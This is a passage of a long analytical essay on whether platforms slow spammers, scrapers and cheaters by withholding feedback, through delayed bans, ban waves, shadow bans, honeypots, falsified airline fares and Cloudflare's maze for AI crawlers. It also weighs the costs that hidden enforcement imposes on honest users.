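The measure was a warning to the user that the account seemed to be automated. Instagram refused further requests from the web until the user acknowledged it. From 24 March to 6 April 2023, the researchers compared about 800,000 accounts for which the system could choose the warning with about 800,000 for which it could not. Having the warning available reduced weighted scraping requests by 15%. The system chose it 13% of the time.

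The researchers then extended the warning to more accounts. Between 25 April and 8 May, the system selected it only 4% of the time. Within about five or six weeks of the start of the test, traffic from some abusive accounts was resuming almost immediately after the warning appeared, which suggests that the scrapers' operators had programmed them to acknowledge it. A notice that anyone can dismiss by acknowledging it is easy for a program to get past, and the attacker can see at once what Instagram wants and whether the response worked.

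Despite this, the 14-day average of weighted scraping requests fell by 24% between 6 April and 8 May. Wilson and colleagues take this as a sign that their changes helped overall. The p-value was 0.006, so a difference this large would arise from ordinary variation less than one time in 100 if nothing had really changed. The p-value does not show what caused the fall. Unlike the 15% figure, which comes from comparing randomly chosen groups, the 24% figure compares two dates, so anything else that happened in those weeks could have contributed.

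Scrapers can also adapt to the measure itself. Analysts wrote rules to label requests as scraping. In the example Wilson and colleagues give, a rule looks for requests that name a common Python tool and go to a certain part of the site. A scraper who changed the tool's name in the request would no longer match that rule, so the scraping would continue without being counted. Freeman, one of the paper's authors, has warned about using one metric for both purposes, and that warning applies here.

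If the system did reduce scraping after some operators had learned to get past the warning, it did so by switching to other responses. This didn't require secrecy, but the system had to detect that the warning was failing, which daily retraining let it do without an engineer rewriting the rules. Adapting this way shortens the phases of the defender's cycle in which the attacker is ahead, whereas delay lengthens the phase in which the attacker doesn't yet know that anything has gone wrong.

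A system of this kind would have trouble detecting the benefits of delay, even if delayed removal were among its options. It predicts results over a fixed period after each action, while the benefit that DeKoven and colleagues claim for delay is that the detector still works months later. Wilson and colleagues leave longer-term results to future work. The system also assumes that its action on one account doesn't affect the others. But an operator with 1,000 accounts can use what they learn from one on the other 999, so part of the harm from a visible response appears in accounts that the system counts separately.

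The same assumption can mislead researchers who randomly assign accounts to groups. If operators have accounts in both groups, what they learn from the treated accounts may change how they run the untreated ones, and the difference between the groups then understates or hides the effect of what they learned. The Instagram services appear to have adjusted each account separately, since the control accounts stayed above the limit while the blocked accounts dropped below it. Scrapers who use one program for all their accounts might not adjust them separately.

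### Ban waves in online games

Game companies also delay enforcement through ban waves, in which they collect the names of detected cheaters and ban them all at once, perhaps weeks later. Ban waves can protect detection methods in the same way as Riot Games' delayed bans.

Delaying bans hides which version of a cheat led to a ban. Suppose a seller releases five versions in a month, and the game's software detects only the third. If bans are immediate, the seller sees them begin on the day the third version comes out. If they are all issued at the end of the month, customers who installed all five versions lose their accounts together, and the seller knows only that at least one version was detectable.

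The seller can still find out which one by running each version on a separate account and waiting for the next wave. If the company detects the same things in that wave, one more month is enough whether there are two versions or five, because the seller can test them all at once. Delay slows each round of learning, but a seller with plenty of accounts can test many guesses per round. Slow-moving search rankings have the same weakness, because a spammer with 1,000 pages can study them in parallel.

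Ban waves also differ from Instagram's removals in that a player can't overlook a ban. Instalex and Instazood may have sent follows for months without learning that Instagram was deleting them, but everyone in a ban wave finds out on the same day. The seller will also notice a wave more easily than scattered bans, since its customers will all complain at once.

Riot's figures on how many games cheaters play before a ban are not enough to show whether the delay protects detection. That would require recording how many days cheat sellers took to get around each detection method.

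A fair test would also have to randomly assign cheating programs, rather than players, to immediate bans or ban waves, and compare how long each group of programs took to escape detection. If a company instead banned half of one seller's customers at once and the other half a month later, the seller would learn everything from the first half, and the delay would only let the others spoil more games. With only a few large sellers, even a test that randomized programs would have the same problem as the Instagram experiment, in which thousands of accounts represented a handful of opponents.

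## Do shadow bans fool spammers and bots?

Delayed bans and ban waves postpone an account owner's discovery that the platform has detected the account, while a shadow ban is meant to keep the owner from ever finding out.

### From bulletin boards to Reddit

Shadow bans date back at least to the mid-1980s, when Citadel, a program for running dial-up bulletin boards, had a "twit bit" that operators could switch on to hide a troublesome user's messages from everyone else. The name "shadow ban" probably comes from moderators of the forum Something Awful, who briefly used the technique in 2001.

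Forum owners hoped that people who posted to start quarrels would lose interest if nobody replied. Michael Pryor of the software company Fog Creek argued separately in 2006 that a spammer who comes back to check on a post will find it still there and leave satisfied. A visible ban gives the spammer a reason to start again under another name. *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (2023) points out that anonymity lets people get around a ban by opening a new account.

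Reddit adopted shadow bans for the same reason, and hid banned users' profile pages as well as their posts. According to The Next Web's *Reddit replaces shadowbans with suspensions to punish spammers and trolls* (2015), this kept spam rings from trying more complex methods. But the shadow ban was also Reddit's only site-wide ban, as TechRaptor reports, so administrators used it on people who were not spammers. Those people were not told what they had done wrong and had no regular way to appeal.

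In November 2015 Reddit added suspensions. A suspended user gets a message giving the reason and duration, can appeal by replying, and can read the site but not post or vote. In its announcement, quoted in SlashGear's *Reddit Ditches Shadowbans, Intros User Profile Suspensions*, Reddit called the shadow ban "great for dealing with bots/spam rings" but "woefully inadequate for real human beings".

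Headlines at the time announced the end of shadow bans, but TechRaptor specified that suspensions would replace them for non-spammers. Reddit was still using shadow bans in 2021. *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (lyra, 2026) describes a fault that year that briefly showed lyra, a volunteer moderator of several small communities, Reddit's internal reasons for removing posts. One label reads "shadowban applied on 10-27-2021".

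*Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* quotes a Meta patent, filed in 2011 and granted in 2015, under which a commenter can still see a comment that Facebook has blocked. A second Meta patent, on hiding scam posts on Facebook Marketplace, uses the term "shadow ban".

### Looking from a second account

Pryor's spammer checks the post from the account that made it. An operator who has heard of shadow bans can look from a second account, or without logging in where the site allows it, and can automate this check for every account on a schedule. Ordinary people have less reason to think of it. One Reddit user who was shadow banned by accident spent a year posting to nobody. So shadow bans may work best on ordinary users, the people Reddit thought they suited least.

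Some ordinary users check whether they have been shadow banned. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites a survey of how users diagnosed their own shadow bans. The most common sign was a drop in engagement, which 44% reported, and 42% had looked from a second account. Spammers have more reason to check because their income depends on being seen.

However, an operator who checks from a second account learns only that the platform has hidden something. Another label that lyra reproduces, for a comment removed as potential spam, lists a spam score of 0.73, an account age of about an hour and a half, four user reports, the internet provider, and details of the browser and its language settings. The operator sees none of this and still has to work out what to change.

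### What a check costs

Whether it is profitable to check accounts for shadow bans depends on the price of a check and the price of a new account. In this invented example, a working spam account earns 10 cents a day, and the platform bans accounts after 20 days on average, with the same risk every day. The operator replaces a visibly banned account at once. A shadow-banned account earns nothing, but the operator doesn't replace it until checking it or giving up on it. The table shows the average daily profit per account under the most profitable schedule for checking and replacing accounts.

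| Enforcement | New account costs $1 | New account costs $0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible ban | 5.0 cents | 9.5 cents |
| Shadow ban, a check costs 0.1 cent | 4.8 cents | 9.2 cents |
| Shadow ban, a check costs 10 cents | 2.9 cents | 7.0 cents |
| Shadow ban, checking impossible | 1.9 cents | 7.0 cents |

If checking for a shadow ban is nearly free, the operator checks about once a day, and secrecy reduces profit by only 3% to 4%. If a check costs 10 cents and an account costs a dollar, the operator checks about every eleven days and loses about 40% of the profit. When a new account costs no more than a check, the operator replaces every account once a week without checking. Secrecy therefore reduces profit most when both checks and accounts are expensive. An operator who gives each account's posts their own link can also check for free by watching the clicks.

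Checking Twitter accounts for shadow bans was once quick and easy. In *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020) tested more than 2.5 million profiles in April 2020. They used 86 machines, covered about 100 profiles a second, and report that Twitter did not slow them down. At that rate, an operator could check 1,000 accounts in ten seconds. A public website, shadowban.eu, also let anyone test an account by name.

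Platforms can make it harder for spammers to check whether they have been shadow banned. If a site shows posts only to logged-in users, every check needs an account, and the platform can look for accounts that do little but look up the same few authors. Twitter, now called X, has restricted researchers' access to its data since June 2023, which probably made checking harder for spammers too.

Personalized feeds make checks for shadow bans harder to interpret. If a post is missing from search results for the author's exact name, something is probably wrong, but its absence from one person's recommended videos proves little, because everyone gets different ones. Interview studies cited in the 2026 TikTok paper found that users treat a gap in views between two similar posts as definitive proof of a shadow ban. The paper aims to show where this kind of comparison fails.

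A platform can also hide a post from only some users. If it hides the post from a random half, an operator who checks from one other account will miss the ban half the time, but one who checks from five will miss it only about 3% of the time. If it hides the post from a random tenth, the operator needs 22 accounts to have a 90% chance of noticing, but 90% of the audience still sees the spam. Random hiding is therefore hardest to detect when it prevents the least harm. A platform does better if it shows the post to accounts it suspects the operator owns and hides it from everyone else, but it has to recognise those accounts first.

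Secrecy also works less well once people expect it. *Content Moderation with Shadowbanning*, an economic model of ordinary users, gives each user a belief about how likely the platform is to shadow-ban. In the model, the platform prefers shadow bans to no moderation as long as that belief is not too high. Professional spammers on Reddit have had good reason to think shadow bans are likely since at least 2015, when the company publicly recommended them for spam rings.

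### Whom Twitter's shadow bans hit

Le Merrer and colleagues wanted to test Twitter's explanation for restricted accounts. In July 2018 the company had denied shadow-banning anyone and described some of the restrictions as bugs it had fixed. The researchers checked whether Twitter left an account out of search suggestions, left it out of search results, or replaced its posts with a notice that the tweet was unavailable. Other readers can see the notice, so this last restriction isn't hidden from them. The tests could miss other kinds of restriction, so the researchers regard their figures as a minimum.

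Researchers started from four groups of accounts and followed each account's replies and retweets outwards to build a network around it. Shadow-banned accounts made up 2.34% of the networks around random accounts, 1.97% around accounts that the website Bot Sentinel listed as bots, 0.74% around celebrities and 0.50% around members of the French parliament.

The networks around listed bots contained slightly fewer banned accounts than those around random accounts, although the researchers had chosen the bots as likely targets. But most of the accounts counted were ones the bots had replied to or retweeted, or ones those accounts had replied to or retweeted in turn, so the comparison doesn't show how often Twitter banned the bots themselves. The researchers also could draw the random group's starting accounts only from those created before late 2015, which excluded disposable accounts that spammers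 had opened recently.

The bans were heavily clustered. In one network of 703 accounts, Twitter had restricted about 319, whereas a bug affecting 2.34% of users at random would have restricted about 16. Accounts in contact with a banned account were banned 9.3% of the time, about four times the average. Random bugs are therefore an unlikely explanation. The clustering is consistent with Twitter hiding whole rings of spam accounts, but also with it hiding a community of real people who talk about the same things.

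For *Silenced on social media* (2023), Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes audited about 25,000 US Twitter accounts several times in 2020 and 2021 and found that shadow bans were fairly rare. Accounts that behaved like bots were more likely to be shadow banned, and verified or older accounts were less likely. Twitter was also more likely to push an account's replies further down if the account used offensive language or posted about political topics, on the left or the right.

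A poster from the same project by Jaidka, Churina and colleagues, *Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?*, describes the method. The researchers drew users from 1,607 US counties and ran their names through shadowban.eu in six rounds, five within six weeks in the summer of 2020 and the last in June 2021. Of the accounts tested, 6.2% had a shadow ban at least once. Le Merrer and colleagues found a lower rate, 2.34%, partly because the poster's figure combines results from several dates and includes the demotion of replies, which Le Merrer and colleagues did not test for.

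Hashtags such as #Pride and #BLM were associated with bans in 2020 but not in 2021. If spam signals changed as quickly, spammers' knowledge of them would also go out of date, but the audit does not show whether those signals changed that quickly.

Both studies tested which accounts had shadow bans, but neither measured whether the bans made spammers adapt more slowly. Le Merrer and colleagues had a single snapshot and left the question of how bans develop over time for later work. Jaidka and colleagues tested accounts repeatedly, but they could test only accounts that still existed, so those that Twitter had openly suspended dropped out. An outsider also can't tell when a spammer abandons a hidden account and opens another, because nothing public connects the two. The platform is much better placed to connect them.

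### How long does a hidden account stay in use?

A direct test would compare how long spammers keep using shadow-banned accounts with how soon they replace visibly banned ones. No study published through 2026 appears to have done this. Shadow bans are the best-known way to withhold feedback, but they have the least direct evidence. The closest result is from Instagram, where services kept making follows that Instagram removed a day later. However, Instagram was deleting individual follows rather than hiding accounts.

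Researchers have compared hidden and visible moderation of ordinary commenters. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) studied 412 million Facebook comments. They compared comments on either side of the score at which Facebook's system hides or deletes them. Deleting comments reduced later rule-breaking in threads of up to 20 comments, even among other participants. Hiding them had small effects that were not statistically significant.

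Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, note that Facebook told commenters about deletions. Ordinary people who learn of a penalty may start following the rules, which is a good reason to tell them, but a spammer who learns of one looks for a way around it. A platform would want spammers to carry on as before when it hides their posts. The study can't show whether they would, because its commenters weren't trying to reach people for money.

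Grüning and Katsaros ran two randomized trials on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, with 100,000 users in each. In the second, a filter cut views of offensive posts by 95%, yet people visited, read and posted about as much as before, and wrote as many offensive posts. The researchers randomized who saw the filtered feed, not whose posts Nextdoor hid, so the trials can't show how authors respond when their posts are hidden. Nextdoor's members also join with their real names and home addresses, so replacement accounts are much harder to get than on Reddit.

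Reddit's own figures don't show how long spammers take to notice a shadow ban. In June 2026 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, reported that the company was blocking 23 million views of spam a day, according to PPC Land. Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*, adds that Reddit's updated AI systems stop about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day.

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) used automated accounts to study TikTok's recommendations. TikTok banned five of the accounts towards the end of the study, and the researchers later found that it had banned 15 more after the study finished. In Italy the bans came so fast that the audit could not go ahead. When the researchers examined the banned accounts, they found that some of their proxy servers were not in the countries the provider had claimed, which may have caused the bans. They advise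 others to check their proxies and, because hidden bans could have distorted their results without their noticing, to check every account again after an audit.

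## Do honeypots slow attackers or only expose them?

A shadow ban hides from attackers what the platform has done to their accounts, while a honeypot hides that the account, address or page they are dealing with belongs to the defender. Many honeypots only record who touches them, which helps the defender learn but doesn't slow the attacker's learning. Others withhold feedback by keeping attackers busy or giving them wrong information, as the botnet researchers did with their false "address unknown" replies.

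### Recording who takes the bait

The simplest honeypot is the spam trap, an email address that nobody uses. Nobody has signed it up for anything, so almost all the mail it receives is unsolicited. In *Social Honeypots*, Webb, Caverlee and Pu applied the idea to MySpace, then the largest social network. They opened 51 accounts, one for each US state and one for Washington, D.C. The profiles were identical except for location, and all described an athletic single person. Software kept the accounts logged in around the clock, saved the profile of anyone who sent a friend request, and then refused the request.

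Between October 2007 and the start of February 2008, the traps received 1,570 friend requests from spam profiles. More than half of these profiles (57.2%) had copied their "About me" text from another profile. The profiles contained thousands of links, which led through chains of redirects to only a handful of web pages. Those few pages are probably more useful to a filter than the profiles, which spammers can replace easily.

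Lee, Caverlee and Webb, in *Uncovering Social Spammers*, used trapped profiles to train classifiers. They combined 627 of the trapped MySpace profiles with 388 honest ones they had labelled themselves, and the best classifier sorted 99.2% of them correctly. The wording of the "About me" text was the most useful clue, and it is hard for a spammer to change because it contains the sales pitch. On Twitter, where the classifier had to separate spammers, promoters and honest users, it was right 89.0% of the time.

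The results were worse on profiles that the researchers had not chosen in advance. In samples of 43,000 MySpace profiles, the classifier flagged about 30, and at best about 70% of those were spam. In samples of 1,000 Twitter accounts, it flagged about 20. Three quarters of these were spam in the first sample and 82% in the third, after inspectors added their corrections to the training data.

Lee and colleagues blame the weaker MySpace result on timing, because the traps ran in 2007 and the other profiles dated partly from 2006. If they are right, the wording of spam changed enough in about a year to make the classifier less accurate, so a platform would have to keep its traps running. Spam was also much rarer in the large samples than in the training data, where it made up 62% of profiles. When spam is rare, even a few honest users flagged by mistake make up a large share of the profiles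 a classifier flags.

In *Seven Months with the Devils* (2011), Lee, Eoff and Caverlee ran 60 traps on Twitter for seven months and caught about 36,000 accounts, or 23,869 after removing repeats. Twitter eventually suspended 5,562 of these (23%), on average 18 days after the account first contacted a trap and in one case 204 days after. Many of the accounts Twitter left alone also promoted things aggressively, for example by following thousands of people and soon unfollowing them.

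The researchers' main classifier was right 98.4% of the time. To check that it had not just learned what kind of account follows honeypots, they tested it on 2,833 accounts that ordinary users had reported and Twitter had suspended. It recognised 96.75% of them, and a refined version recognised 98.37%. The sample included no honest accounts, so the test did not measure how many honest users the classifier would flag.

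They also simulated spammers who had learned what exposed them. This meant removing the strongest clues, which were whom an account followed and who followed it. Accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 95.4%, so spammers would have to change several habits at once to escape detection. But deleting clues from a dataset only roughly approximates real adaptation, since spammers might also invent tricks that the remaining clues would not reveal.

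In the adversarial cycle, traps like these shorten Attack and Detect, the two phases that favour the attacker. If Twitter had acted on every contact with a trap, it could have stopped some accounts 18 days sooner. Their owners would also have discovered the suspensions sooner and could have started work on replacements. Users would have seen less spam, but it would have been no harder for the spammers to work out what to change.

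### How attackers recognise a trap

Requests to the MySpace traps fell from 1,271 in the first 63 days, about 20 a day, to 299 in the last 61 days, about 5 a day. The traps received 264 requests around Columbus Day, Halloween and Thanksgiving, far too few for those holidays to explain the drop.

Webb and colleagues suggest that spammers may have realised the accounts were honeypots. All 51 accounts refused every friend request, so each request wasted a spammer's effort. The researchers refused requests to see which spammers would keep trying, and because they feared that MySpace would mistake an account with hundreds of spammer friends for a spammer. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. One large spam operation may instead have closed down, or MySpace may have become better at removing spam profiles.

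A platform can also expose its own traps by suspending the accounts that contact them. Suppose a spammer has a list of 10,000 targets, ten of which are traps, and divides it equally among 100 sending accounts. If the platform immediately suspends every account that contacts a trap, the spammer loses about ten accounts. The other 90 have contacted about 9,000 targets, and the spammer now knows that none of these is a trap. Spammers could have used the same kind of splitting to find spam traps from the counts that Microsoft used to publish.

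Waiting a few weeks before suspending the trapped accounts would hide the connection between the trap and the suspension, but the accounts could send spam in the meantime. Training a classifier on the trapped accounts avoids some of this spam. The platform can then suspend accounts for behaving like the trapped ones, including many that have never touched a trap, so spammers learn little from a suspension about where the traps are.

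A trap also has to attract spammers. *A Taste of Tweets* reports experiments on which behaviours of a decoy account draw Twitter spammers. Such tests show which targets spammers prefer and help defenders design better bait.

### How many decoys are enough?

*SODEXO* (Zhu, Clark and colleagues, 2012) models a more ambitious trap, a decoy that infiltrates botnets like Koobface. These botnets spread when infected accounts send their friends links to malware. The decoy is a fake account that clicks every such link and poses as another infected computer. The botnet then gives the decoy links to pass on, and the decoy reports them to the social network's blacklist. Speed matters because, according to an estimate the paper cites, blacklists took 25 days on average to list a malicious link, while most clicks came within 48 hours.

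The model is like that of an epidemic. Let u be the share of users in the botnet, b the number of new users each bot recruits per day when nobody else is infected, c the share of bots that their owners clean up each day, and s the share of the botnet's links that the network has not yet blacklisted. The botnet's share then changes at the rate

du/dt = b·s·u(1 − u) − c·u

and settles at u = 1 − c/(b·s), provided that b·s is larger than c. Decoys lower s, because the model assumes that the network blacklists every link a decoy receives.

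With invented values of 0.11 for b and 0.1 for c, the botnet settles at 9.1% of users if there are no decoys. If the botnet gives each member 0.1% of its links, 50 decoys inside it reveal about 5% of the links, and the botnet settles at 4.3%. So a few decoys can halve a botnet that barely recruits fast enough to replace its losses. A botnet that recruits much faster would shrink far less.

The number of new decoys needed depends on how quickly the botnet's operator finds the old ones. Keeping 50 in place takes 2.5 new decoys a day if each lasts 20 days on average, and five a day if each lasts ten. The model treats this detection rate as fixed, which is optimistic, because an operator could give each bot a few unique links and see which ones the network blacklists. The network would then lose its decoys sooner if it acted on their reports sooner.

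The model also considers how much a decoy should obey. The operator sends more commands to bots that respond often and seem trustworthy, so an inactive decoy learns nothing. But carrying out the commands may mean sending spam to real people. In the model, the decoy's best level of activity is inversely proportional to the harm done by obeying. Each extra decoy also brings in fewer commands as the botnet grows, and almost none in a very large botnet.

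Zhu and colleagues suggest that decoys could stay active without harming anyone by sending their spam to each other. A botnet operator could catch them with the kind of canary used to find filters, by ordering every bot to send a message to an account the operator controls and dropping any whose messages don't arrive.

*Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (Huang, Huang and Zhu, 2021) reviews a related result about intruders in computer networks. A defender can do better by keeping an intruder occupied in a honeypot than by ejecting them on detection, because the intruder continues to reveal their methods. The defender has to weigh what they learn from each extra hour against the risk that the intruder notices and escapes.

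### Wrong fares for scrapers

Some travel agencies and price-comparison sites use bots to copy airlines' fares without permission. Each request makes the airline's IT provider calculate a fare in real time, and almost none leads directly to a sale. Chiapponi, Dacier and colleagues (2021), in *Scraping airlines bots*, worked with one such provider. They had noticed that when the provider blocked a type of bot, traffic from that type disappeared, because the operators could change their bots within minutes. The same happened when bots received fares far from the real ones, so the operators were evidently checking their data.

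The researchers therefore built a copy of one airline's booking site that looked up the real fare and could change it slightly before replying. A commercial service that already recognised bots by the details of their browsers forwarded requests from one type of bot to the copy. The researchers planned to give true fares for three days, then add 5% to the fares in a random 10% of requests. They would count the trial as a success if the bots carried on as before for the next 14 days.

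The first trial, in December 2019, failed before the researchers had altered any fares. They forwarded only 10% of the bots' requests to the honeypot and let the rest reach the real site. After 23 hours, traffic from these bots fell sharply on both sites. After 47 hours, the researchers raised the share to 50%, and within half an hour the traffic had vanished.

The logs suggested how the bots might have recognised the copy. Each request included a code for the type of route, and one code meant a flight between the airline's home airport and Europe. Some bots used this code for routes that didn't include the home airport. The real site answers such a contradictory request with a page saying that no flights are available, but the copy returned a fare. These requests got the bots no fares on the real site, so the researchers think they were tests. Such tests would check whether the site is genuine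 rather than whether a filter has caught the bot.

The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. The provider did not normally store request contents, so the researchers couldn't check whether these bots had always sent contradictory requests. In a three-hour test shortly before the trial, the contradictory requests began only after about two hours, which supports the idea that the copy prompted them. However, these bots' traffic had varied a lot from day to day before the trial.

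For the second trial, the researchers corrected the copy and chose bots with a more regular schedule, sending 300 to 500 requests in the same 40 minutes each day. The researchers forwarded all of this traffic to the copy. The trial ran for 56 days, from 7 January to 2 March 2020, and the copy served altered fares on 53 of them. The bots kept to their schedule and sent an average of 410 requests a day. They disappeared on 3 March, a day after the government of the airline's home country issued its first major travel restrictions of the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers think the operator no longer had a reason to collect the fares.

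Blocked scrapers react much faster than that. In *An industrial perspective on web scraping characteristics and open issues*, Chiapponi, Dacier and colleagues describe the experience of Amadeus, which runs booking systems for airlines. Amadeus says scrapers used to take about 24 hours to get round a new blocking rule, but by 2022 took only a couple of hours. The researchers assume that the scrapers employ people to watch the bots day and night.

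The gap between two hours and 53 days overstates what the wrong fares achieved. The trial had no comparison group of similar bots that the provider blocked or left alone, and the bots might have run unchanged for 53 days even with correct fares. The operation was small and had not yet met any countermeasures, so the operator may have had little reason to watch the bots closely. In the first trial, the bots left after about two days, although they received correct fares.

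The wrong fares also did the scraper little harm. Over the 53 days, the copy raised the fare in about 2,200 of 21,800 requests, and the average error was 0.5%. The researchers conclude that the operator either had no true fares for comparison or did not check closely enough to notice. But they had already seen large errors drive bots away within minutes. False data is therefore likely to go undetected longest when it does the scraper the least harm, much as a shadow ban is hardest to detect when it hides posts from only a few users.

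The airline's provider could still benefit in two other ways. It could send bots stored fares instead of calculating new ones, although the copy in the trial needed the real fare each time and so did not yet save that work. The provider can also keep observing the bots, which it can't do after blocking them.

In the trial, the researchers could estimate how many IP addresses the bots were using only because the bots stayed for weeks. Scrapers hide behind services that relay their requests through ordinary people's internet connections, and some of these services advertise tens of millions of addresses. If the bots had drawn addresses at random from a pool of 70 million, the trial's 22,991 requests would have included only about four repeats, but more than 5,600 addresses appeared more than once. The researchers estimate that the pool held a few tens of thousands of addresses, which is small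 enough for a website to track.

A customer whom the system mistook for a bot would see a plausible fare, then get an error when they tried to book. The researchers found no such errors during the trials, but they had deliberately chosen bots that the service could identify very precisely.

In the thesis *Detecting and Mitigating the New Generation of Scraping Bots* (2023), Chiapponi recommends deception because, unlike other countermeasures, a convincing false answer has no side effects from which scrapers can tell that the site has detected them.

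### A maze for crawlers

Other defences waste a bot's time on each request without pretending to be the real site. Some, called tarpits, hold the connection open and reply very slowly or not at all. Others make the bot solve a cryptographic puzzle that uses up computing time. An operator who watches response times can easily notice either kind.

*Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) describes a feature from Cloudflare, a web security company, that deceives crawlers and wastes their time. It mainly targets crawlers that collect text for AI companies and ignore websites' requests to stay away. When Cloudflare detects one, it sends the crawler into a set of linked pages written by a generative model. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Poisoning* (2025) reports that the pages look realistic but have nothing to do with the site the crawler came for.

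The reason Cloudflare gives for building its AI maze is the same one Chiapponi and colleagues give. The Decoder's *Cloudflare unveils AI maze to trap unwanted web crawlers* quotes the company as saying that blocking can "alert the attacker that you are on to them" and lead to an endless arms race. This explains why Cloudflare built the maze but is not evidence that crawlers adapt to it more slowly than to blocking. To test that, Cloudflare would have to trap some operators' crawlers, block others', and compare how soon each group changed its methods.

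The maze probably works better against crawlers that gather text in bulk than against scrapers looking for specific data. A scraper looking for the price of a particular flight would quickly detect that the page contained no price. A bulk crawler has less to check against, because its operator may not know what each site is supposed to contain. It may continue through the maze until it reaches a page limit or someone inspects the text.

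Cloudflare also uses the maze to identify bots. The Register's *Cloudflare builds an AI to lead AI scraper bots* (2025) quotes the company as saying that "no real human would go four links deep" into such pages. Cloudflare adds visitors who do so to its list of known bots. If it later blocks these bots, their operators will learn that they have been detected, but will have trouble telling which site or page exposed them, since the block may come long after the visit and on a different site.

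If four links is close to the real cut-off, operators can program their crawlers to turn back after three without ever learning whether Cloudflare has caught them, though they would also miss genuine pages deeper in a site. Cloudflare says it will work on making the links to the maze harder to spot and fitting them into the structure of each website. That would help against operators who look for the entrance, but not against those who limit how deep their crawlers go.

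## What does withholding cost honest users, and what does the law allow?

An airline's provider loses little by sending wrong fares to a visitor that really is a bot. But every filter also catches some honest people, and they can't ask the platform to correct a mistake they don't know about.

### Mistakes that nobody reports

Suppose a platform silently hides 1,000 accounts, 90 of them by mistake, which is roughly the error rate Meta reports for its enforcement as a whole. If the platform told the owners, some of the 90 would appeal, and engineers could learn from each successful appeal where the classifier goes wrong. A platform that hides its decisions loses most of these corrections. If it measures its accuracy by how many appeals users win, it will also look more accurate, because fewer users will appeal.

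Users can also struggle to contest a ban they can see if the platform withholds the details. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes cases that the New York Times investigated in July 2026, including that of Camille Hanson, who taught English with her husband on Facebook and Instagram to nearly a million followers. In March, Meta told her it had flagged the accounts for deletion for breaking its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. According to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*, Meta never said which post was the problem.

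If Meta had named the post, Hanson could have explained or deleted it. A real fraudster could have used the same information to decide what to change next time. Meta can't give that information only to honest users like Hanson, because its system has classified her as a fraudster.

Athenia Rodney, who runs JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened.

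More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. Meta says its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. A few cases can't show how often Meta is wrong, so they don't contradict Meta's figures. But a lower error rate doesn't help people who are still banned by mistake get their accounts back. Notebookcheck reports that on 4 June Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation, criticised a lack of transparency and consistency.

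### What an explanation teaches

Some of Reddit's volunteer moderators explain why they removed a post, and others remove it without comment. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, used a sample of 32 million posts and found that users who received an explanation had lower odds of having a later post removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from people, so a platform could offer them without much human work.

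The researchers did not assign explanations at random, and communities that give them may attract more careful users. It is also unclear whether posts were removed less often because newcomers learned a community's rules or because spammers learned to avoid its moderators. Honest learning is more likely here, since the explanations often described the community's norms.

*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of Reddit users whose posts had been removed. Those who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again. Among all participants, 37% did not understand why a moderator had removed their post, and 29% expressed some frustration. A platform that withholds explanations from everyone therefore risks losing some honest users and having to remove more posts from others.

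The effect probably depends on the kind of violation and how the moderator describes it, because a person who forgot to label a photo and a person selling fake watches learn different things from the same explanation. *Who, Why, and How*, an observational study of 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit between 2021 and 2025, criticises earlier research for treating all moderation as alike.

A moderator can also explain a rule without revealing how the platform detected the violation. An honest user can follow the rule "New members may not post links to shops", which gives a spammer much less information than the spam score, account age and browser details in Reddit's internal labels would.

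### When a hidden rule sorts people worse

The spam models treat everyone who changes their behaviour as an attacker. Strategic classification, a related field, studies rules that honest people also adapt to, such as a bank's rule for approving loans. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) examine a bank that designs its rule to withstand gaming and also keeps it secret. They define the price of opacity as the rule's error rate when applicants have to guess it, minus its error rate when they know it. If the price is positive, the bank makes more mistakes by hiding the rule.

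In an invented example, a bank wants to lend to anyone whose true score is at least 50. Applicants can raise their score by up to 10 points with tricks such as opening extra credit cards, and they consider a loan worth the effort. The bank therefore sets the threshold at 60. If it publishes the threshold, everyone with a true score between 50 and 60 raises their score to 60 and gets a loan, while nobody below 50 can reach it, so the bank lends to exactly the people it wants to.

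Now suppose the bank hides the threshold, and applicants guess 58 from what happened to their friends. Those who start below 58 improve only to 58, and those already at 58 or 59 do nothing because they think they are safe. So the bank rejects every creditworthy applicant between 50 and 60, although the guess was only two points too low. If applicants instead guess 62, the bank wrongly rejects only those between 50 and 52, who don't try because they think the threshold is out of reach.

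Ghalme and colleagues use the term "enlargement set" for the people whose result changes when the rule is hidden, and prove that the change is always from approval to rejection. Suppose the rule is wrong about 5% of applicants when it is public, and hiding it turns 12% of applicants from approved to rejected. At most 5 of those 12 percentage points can be people the bank should have rejected. The other 7 or more are new mistakes, so the error rate rises by at least 2 points. In general, the price of opacity is positive whenever the enlargement set's share of applicants is more than twice the public rule's error rate.

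Hiding a rule can also do more good than harm, if most of the people who lose out had been gaming it. Spam filters are often closer to this case, because most honest mail passes without any effort from the sender and the people who need to adapt are mainly spammers. But when honest people also have to meet a requirement, as large senders do to reach Gmail users, hiding it excludes them.

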